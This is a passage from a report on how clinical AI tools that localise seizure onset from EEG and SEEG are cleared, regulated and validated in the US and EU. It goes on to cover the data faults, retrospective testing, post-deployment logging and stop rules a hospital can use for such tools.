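In September 2024 the FDA cleared Sourcerer (K241513), which estimates from scalp EEG where in the brain a signal arises. Its clinical test used a reference standard closer to the epileptogenic zone. The company took 256-channel recordings from patients who later had surgery, averaged each patient's spikes, and measured the distance from the estimated source to the nearest edge of the removed tissue. It used the surgical outcome as evidence that the right tissue had been removed.

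| | EZTrack | Sourcerer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Persyst 14, which does not localise | GeoSource, which does |
| Clinical reference standard | Clinicians' SOZ, compared between successful and failed operations | Edge of the removed tissue, with outcome as a check |
| Patients | 91 | No number given |
| Result | Effect size 0.627, p = 0.02 | "Equivalent" to GeoSource |

The summary gives neither the distances nor the difference that would have counted as too large. If the sources GeoSource located were typically 30 mm from the removed tissue, a program whose sources were also 30 mm away would pass. Unless the company treated them differently, a source 15 mm inside the cavity would also score the same as one 15 mm outside it, because both are 15 mm from the edge.

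The company also tested the calculation on simulated signals with no added noise. Two of its three methods recovered the sources exactly, and the third recovered them to within about 7 mm on average. Such a test can catch programming errors, but a real recording contains noise, and a patient's head differs from the idealised one in the software.

EZTrack's summary has a larger published sample than Sourcerer's, but Sourcerer's uses a better reference standard. A hospital would want a single study with both strengths that also reports the positive predictive value for individual contacts.

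### What the FDA's guidance adds

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions Congress set for this exemption. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a measuring system. It must work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result, and must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

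The guidance's examples of signals and patterns include heart tracings, continuous glucose readings and gene sequences, and an SEEG recording fits the same description. A tool that scores contacts is therefore a device, even if its scores come with a clear explanation, and so is a program that looks for lesions on MRI. A language model that reads only written descriptions of seizures could fall outside the definition if it met the other three conditions. The guidance also warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

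In August 2025 the FDA finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance on changing AI-enabled devices after clearance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the changes a company intends to make to a device and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. EZTrack has no such plan, so a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. For a tool that each hospital retrains, like the best version of EpiiSLM, the plan would have to state the test that every retrained model must pass. Such a test would be hard to specify when a hospital may have only a handful of patients to test on.

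The FDA has not finished its broadest guidance on AI devices. In January 2025 it published a draft that covers a device's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the draft's expectations of developers, including validation in representative populations and monitoring for a decline in performance after sale. The FDA made finalising the draft a priority for the 12 months from October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

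There is even less regulatory guidance for tools that write reports with a language model, as EpiiSLM does. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale. It plans to draft guidance within the same 12 months.

The rules are less settled for a hospital that builds its own tool. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, that Congress write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The proposal has some expert support but is not law.

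### European rules

In the European Union, a localisation tool needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer must evaluate the device clinically and keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. Comparison with an existing device is not the main test, as it is in the US 510(k) process. Software that informs treatment falls into a higher class if a wrong decision could lead to surgery, and into the highest class if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Removing healthy brain is irreversible, so a tool that advises on resections could well belong in the highest class. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess software in all these classes.

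The AI Act adds a second set of rules. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, AI software counts as high-risk if it is itself a medical device and needs third-party assessment. That covers localisation tools. But the duties for high-risk software don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than the previous date.

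Despite the postponement, the amended Act still covers medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed exempting them from most of it, as Hogan Lovells explains. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that the Commission can limit duties that the device rules already impose. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, warns that its members may need a fresh designation before they can assess devices under the Act, and that one extra year may be too short. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

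Some of the EU AI Act is already in force, including its bans on practices such as social scoring, but these have little to do with surgery. The certifier DQS (2026) confirms that, as of March 2026, a localisation tool could be certified only under the medical device rules. The later date for the Act's high-risk duties does not change this.

The duties that matter most for a hospital using such a tool are these:

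| Who | Duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Obtain clearance or approval, register and label the device, report serious incidents, and document design changes | Now |
| US hospital | Report deaths that a device may have caused to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker | Now |
| EU manufacturer | Obtain certification, evaluate the device clinically, and monitor it after sale | Now |
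| EU hospital that makes its own tool | Keep it in-house, justify why no marketed device would do, document it, and review experience with it | Now |
| EU manufacturer | Manage risks and data quality, build in logging, and design for human oversight under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| EU hospital using a high-risk tool | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months | 2 August 2028 |

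None of these duties sets a minimum PPV for contacts. A hospital still has to judge the evidence itself.

### Reading the evidence with a checklist

Researchers have written several checklists for medical AI. They are not laws, but journals often expect authors to follow them, and a hospital can use them to find gaps in a manufacturer's file.

| Checklist | When to use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
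| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting how researchers built or tested a prediction model | 27 items, including where the patients came from, how many there were, how the researchers handled missing data and rare classes, and whether the code is available |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging whether such a study is biased and whether it applies to your patients | Questions about participants, inputs, outcome and analysis |
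| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting the first small studies of a tool in live care | How clinicians used it, what errors occurred, how the software changed, and how users learned |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting a randomised trial | The software version, how staff selected and handled inputs, how the output fed into decisions, and an analysis of errors |

A study can satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still be misleading. O'Leary and colleagues stated openly that they had chosen FREEZ's cut-off from the same scores they used to report its PPV. Good reporting let readers find the problem but didn't remove it. PROBAST+AI is the more useful checklist for a hospital deciding whether to believe a result. Applied to the test of EpiiSLM on ten Montreal patients, its four areas come out as follows:

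| Area | Question for the reviewer | Answer for EpiiSLM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the test patients resemble those the team would use it on? | No. All ten became completely seizure-free, and a team would want advice on everyone it implants |
| Inputs | Would the team have every input before the operation? | Not for the full version, which receives dysplasia grades that usually come from the removed tissue. The version that reads only recordings passes |
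| Outcome | Is the reference standard independent of the inputs? | No. Surgeons used the SOZ to plan the resection, and the full version receives the SOZ |
| Analysis | Were there enough patients, and did the test stay separate from the design choices? | No. There were ten patients, and the researchers compared designs on them. They did keep each test patient's labels out of training, and they reported confidence intervals |

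A result with a high risk of bias can still be correct, but the published figure may be too high, by an amount nobody can calculate from the paper. The hospital should therefore expect a lower figure from its own patients and decide in advance the lowest figure it will accept.

### Faults in the data

A regulator reviews the software but does not check whether a hospital technician has plugged a cable into the wrong socket. Several ordinary faults like this can produce a plausible list of the wrong electrode contacts.

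| Check before each run | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare contact names in the recording, the electrode plan and the exclusion list, then send a small electrical pulse through one contact per electrode and see which contacts respond most | Swapped plugs or misspelled names, which put a score on the wrong piece of brain |
| Look at every channel before seeing the tool's map, and exclude dead, noisy and white-matter contacts | Hardware noise that looks like disease, or one bad contact that changes the others' scores |
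| Read the sampling rate from the file and compare it with the rate the tool expects | Missing fast activity, windows of the wrong length, or false slow rhythms |
| Plot each contact's frequency spectrum and look for narrow peaks at 50 or 60 Hz and their multiples | Mains noise that the tool counts as fast brain activity |
| Record which reference the file uses, and whether someone has already re-referenced it | One active reference contact that copies its discharge onto every channel |
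| Overlay the electrodes on the MRI and compare sides and depths with the surgeon's record | A left–right flip, or a shift that moves a contact out of the hippocampus |
| Count the usable minutes of each sleep stage, and check the recorder's clock | A list made from waking data by a tool designed for deep sleep |

EZTrack's results can depend heavily on the person preparing the files. Li and Myers state that the software does not detect faulty contacts or contacts in white matter. Staff have to list them in a spreadsheet, using exactly the same contact names as the recording. If the recording calls a contact "POL H1" and the spreadsheet calls it "H1", the software can't match them. If the spreadsheet is missing, the program displays a message and keeps every channel in the analysis.

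One bad contact can distort the scores of good ones, because the software scales all scores to the largest change needed at any contact in the window. In the two-contact example used earlier to explain fragility, the smallest change that destabilised the network was 0.32 at H1 and 0.40 at T5, so H1 scored 0.2 and T5 scored 0. In the model, a dead contact that records nothing has no influence on the others and keeps none of its own activity, so it needs a change of 1.0. Adding one raises H1's score to (1.0 − 0.32) / 1.0 = 0.68 and T5's to 0.60, although nothing in the patient's brain has changed.

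When a map doesn't match the clinicians' own analysis, Li and Myers suggest in the manual, among other things, checking for contacts that staff should have removed. This is sensible, but if staff look for bad contacts only when there is a mismatch, they risk removing contacts until the map matches their analysis and then mistaking it for independent confirmation. Staff should settle the exclusion list before anyone sees the map, and do so in the same way for every patient.

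Sampling errors are hard to spot by eye. Before software reduces a recording to 200 samples a second, it must filter out everything above 100 Hz. If a converter skips the filter, faster activity reappears at a false, lower frequency. American mains noise has a strong harmonic at 180 Hz, which would show up at 200 − 180 = 20 Hz. That lies in the beta band, which carried the most weight in FREEZ. The standard 60 Hz filter won't remove this noise because it now appears at 20 Hz.

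Mains noise can also cause errors when a tool is used in a country with a different mains frequency. A program built in Montreal may remove only a narrow band around 60 Hz and leave 50 Hz noise in recordings from Brno. The noise is usually worst at contacts with poor connections. Because 50 Hz lies in the gamma band, noise at those contacts can look like the fast activity that often marks the start of a seizure.

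Missing sleep is the easiest of these faults to handle, because software can count the minutes of sleep and give no score if there are too few. If a recorder's clock is 12 hours wrong, waking recordings could be treated as deep sleep without any visible error, and EpiiSLM did much worse on waking recordings.

### Testing on the hospital's own past patients

Before a silent run on new patients, a hospital can test the tool on past patients. Staff should use consecutive patients, because hand-picked files from a research archive would be cleaner than the data the tool will get on the ward. They should export the files exactly as they would in live use and keep the software version and every setting fixed. Someone who doesn't know the surgical outcomes should prepare the recordings.

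Such a test is too small to confirm a published accuracy, but it can catch a serious failure. Suppose the manufacturer's results imply that the tool's highest-scoring contact lies in the removed tissue in 80% of cured patients. The hospital tests the tool on data from 20 cured patients and decides beforehand to reject it if it succeeds in 12 or fewer. If the true rate at this hospital is 80%, the hospital would wrongly reject the tool only 3% of the time. It would reject the tool 87% of the time if the rate is 50%, but only 40% of the time if the rate is 65%, so a moderately worse tool would more often pass than fail.

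The hospital can also add faults to copies of the same recordings and see whether the checks or the software catch them. Staff could swap the names of two electrodes, delete the periods of deep sleep, or add 50 Hz noise to ten contacts. If the tool returns a confident list from a damaged file, that fault needs a human check.

### Why a decline is hard to see

Once the tool is in use, a hospital can monitor it by counting how many patients become seizure-free, but a single centre operates on few people. The hospitals in the EPINOV trial each enrolled about seven SEEG patients a year, although some eligible patients may not have joined. Even a centre that operates on 20 patients a year after SEEG would need years to detect a real decline in seizure freedom.

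Suppose 60% of patients normally become seizure-free. The number of operations needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to a lower rate, p, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about

n = [1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (0.6 − p)²

| What goes wrong | Seizure freedom falls to | Operations needed | Years at 20 a year | Years at 7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all cures lost | 30% | 16 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
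| A quarter of all cures lost | 45% | 67 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Tool changes the plan in 30% of patients and halves their chance of a cure | 51% | 186 | 9.3 | 27 |

Each figure should be at least a year longer, because the last patient's result isn't known until then. The bottom row is the most worrying because the tool would be severely harming nearly one patient in three, and a careful hospital with 20 operations a year could take a decade to notice from its results. Results could also worsen because of a run of harder cases, which would make it even more difficult to tell whether the tool was to blame.

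Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling results, provided they all use the same version. Ten centres doing 20 operations a year each would reach 186 in under a year. Hospitals can also look separately at the patients whose plan changed, since any harm is concentrated among them. In the example, that group's rate falls from 60% to 30%, so 16 such patients would be enough. A hospital with six changed plans a year would reach that number in less than three years. But it can find those patients only if it recorded which plans changed and why.

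### What to log, and when to look

A useful log has an entry for every implanted patient, including those who never have surgery. Each entry should include the software version, the recording, the contacts staff excluded, the tool's scores and list, the time the list arrived, the team's plan before and after seeing it, and the tissue the surgeon removed. EZTrack runs on its maker's servers, so a hospital might not otherwise know which version produced a map. The manual describes a command that displays the version number, which staff could save with every run.

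One year after surgery, a reviewer adds the Engel class and the results of memory and language tests. For each patient whose seizures returned, the team asks where the remaining seizures seem to start and whether the tool had flagged that place, missed it, or led the team to rule it out. The reviewer should also look at the successes, since a patient may be seizure-free after losing tissue that only the tool had recommended removing. The hospital needs to repeat the review at two and five years because seizures can return later.

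A hospital can spot signs of a problem sooner by monitoring the tool's behaviour than by waiting for surgical outcomes. If the software normally fails to produce a list for one patient in ten, four failures among ten consecutive patients would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. A sudden rise in the number of flagged contacts, or in disagreements with the team, is also worth investigating. Neither proves that accuracy has fallen, but both can appear within weeks of a change in equipment.

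After an update, the hospital should run the new version on archived recordings from a fixed set of patients and compare its lists with the old ones. If an update changes the list in one patient in ten, a set of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such patient. The comparison alone can't show whether a changed list is better or worse, so the team has to decide. New amplifiers, electrodes or recording software can alter the input as much as an update alters the program. Testing on old recordings can't detect such problems, so the team has to watch the first new patients closely.

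### Switching it off

The hospital should write down its reasons for switching the tool off before the first patient, because a team that has come to like a tool will find explanations for its failures. Given how slowly outcomes accumulate, the rules can't wait for statistical significance. A reasonable set would be:

- Stop at once if a score appears on the wrong contact or the wrong side of the brain, if the maker recalls the version in use, or if nobody can establish which version produced a list.
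- Stop until someone has explained the change if archived patients give different lists after an update that should not have affected them.
- Pause if the tool produces no usable list in four of ten consecutive patients, or if local accuracy falls below the limit set before the test on past patients.
- Review every case in which the tool's advice changed the plan and the patient then lost function or had seizures again. After two such cases in a row, hide the output from the team until the review is finished.

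One named person, who is not the tool's developer and holds no shares in the company that sells it, should have the authority to stop the tool. It should pass the test on past patients again before it goes back into use. While the tool is stopped, the conference can treat patients already in hospital using the plan it wrote before anyone opened the tool's list.
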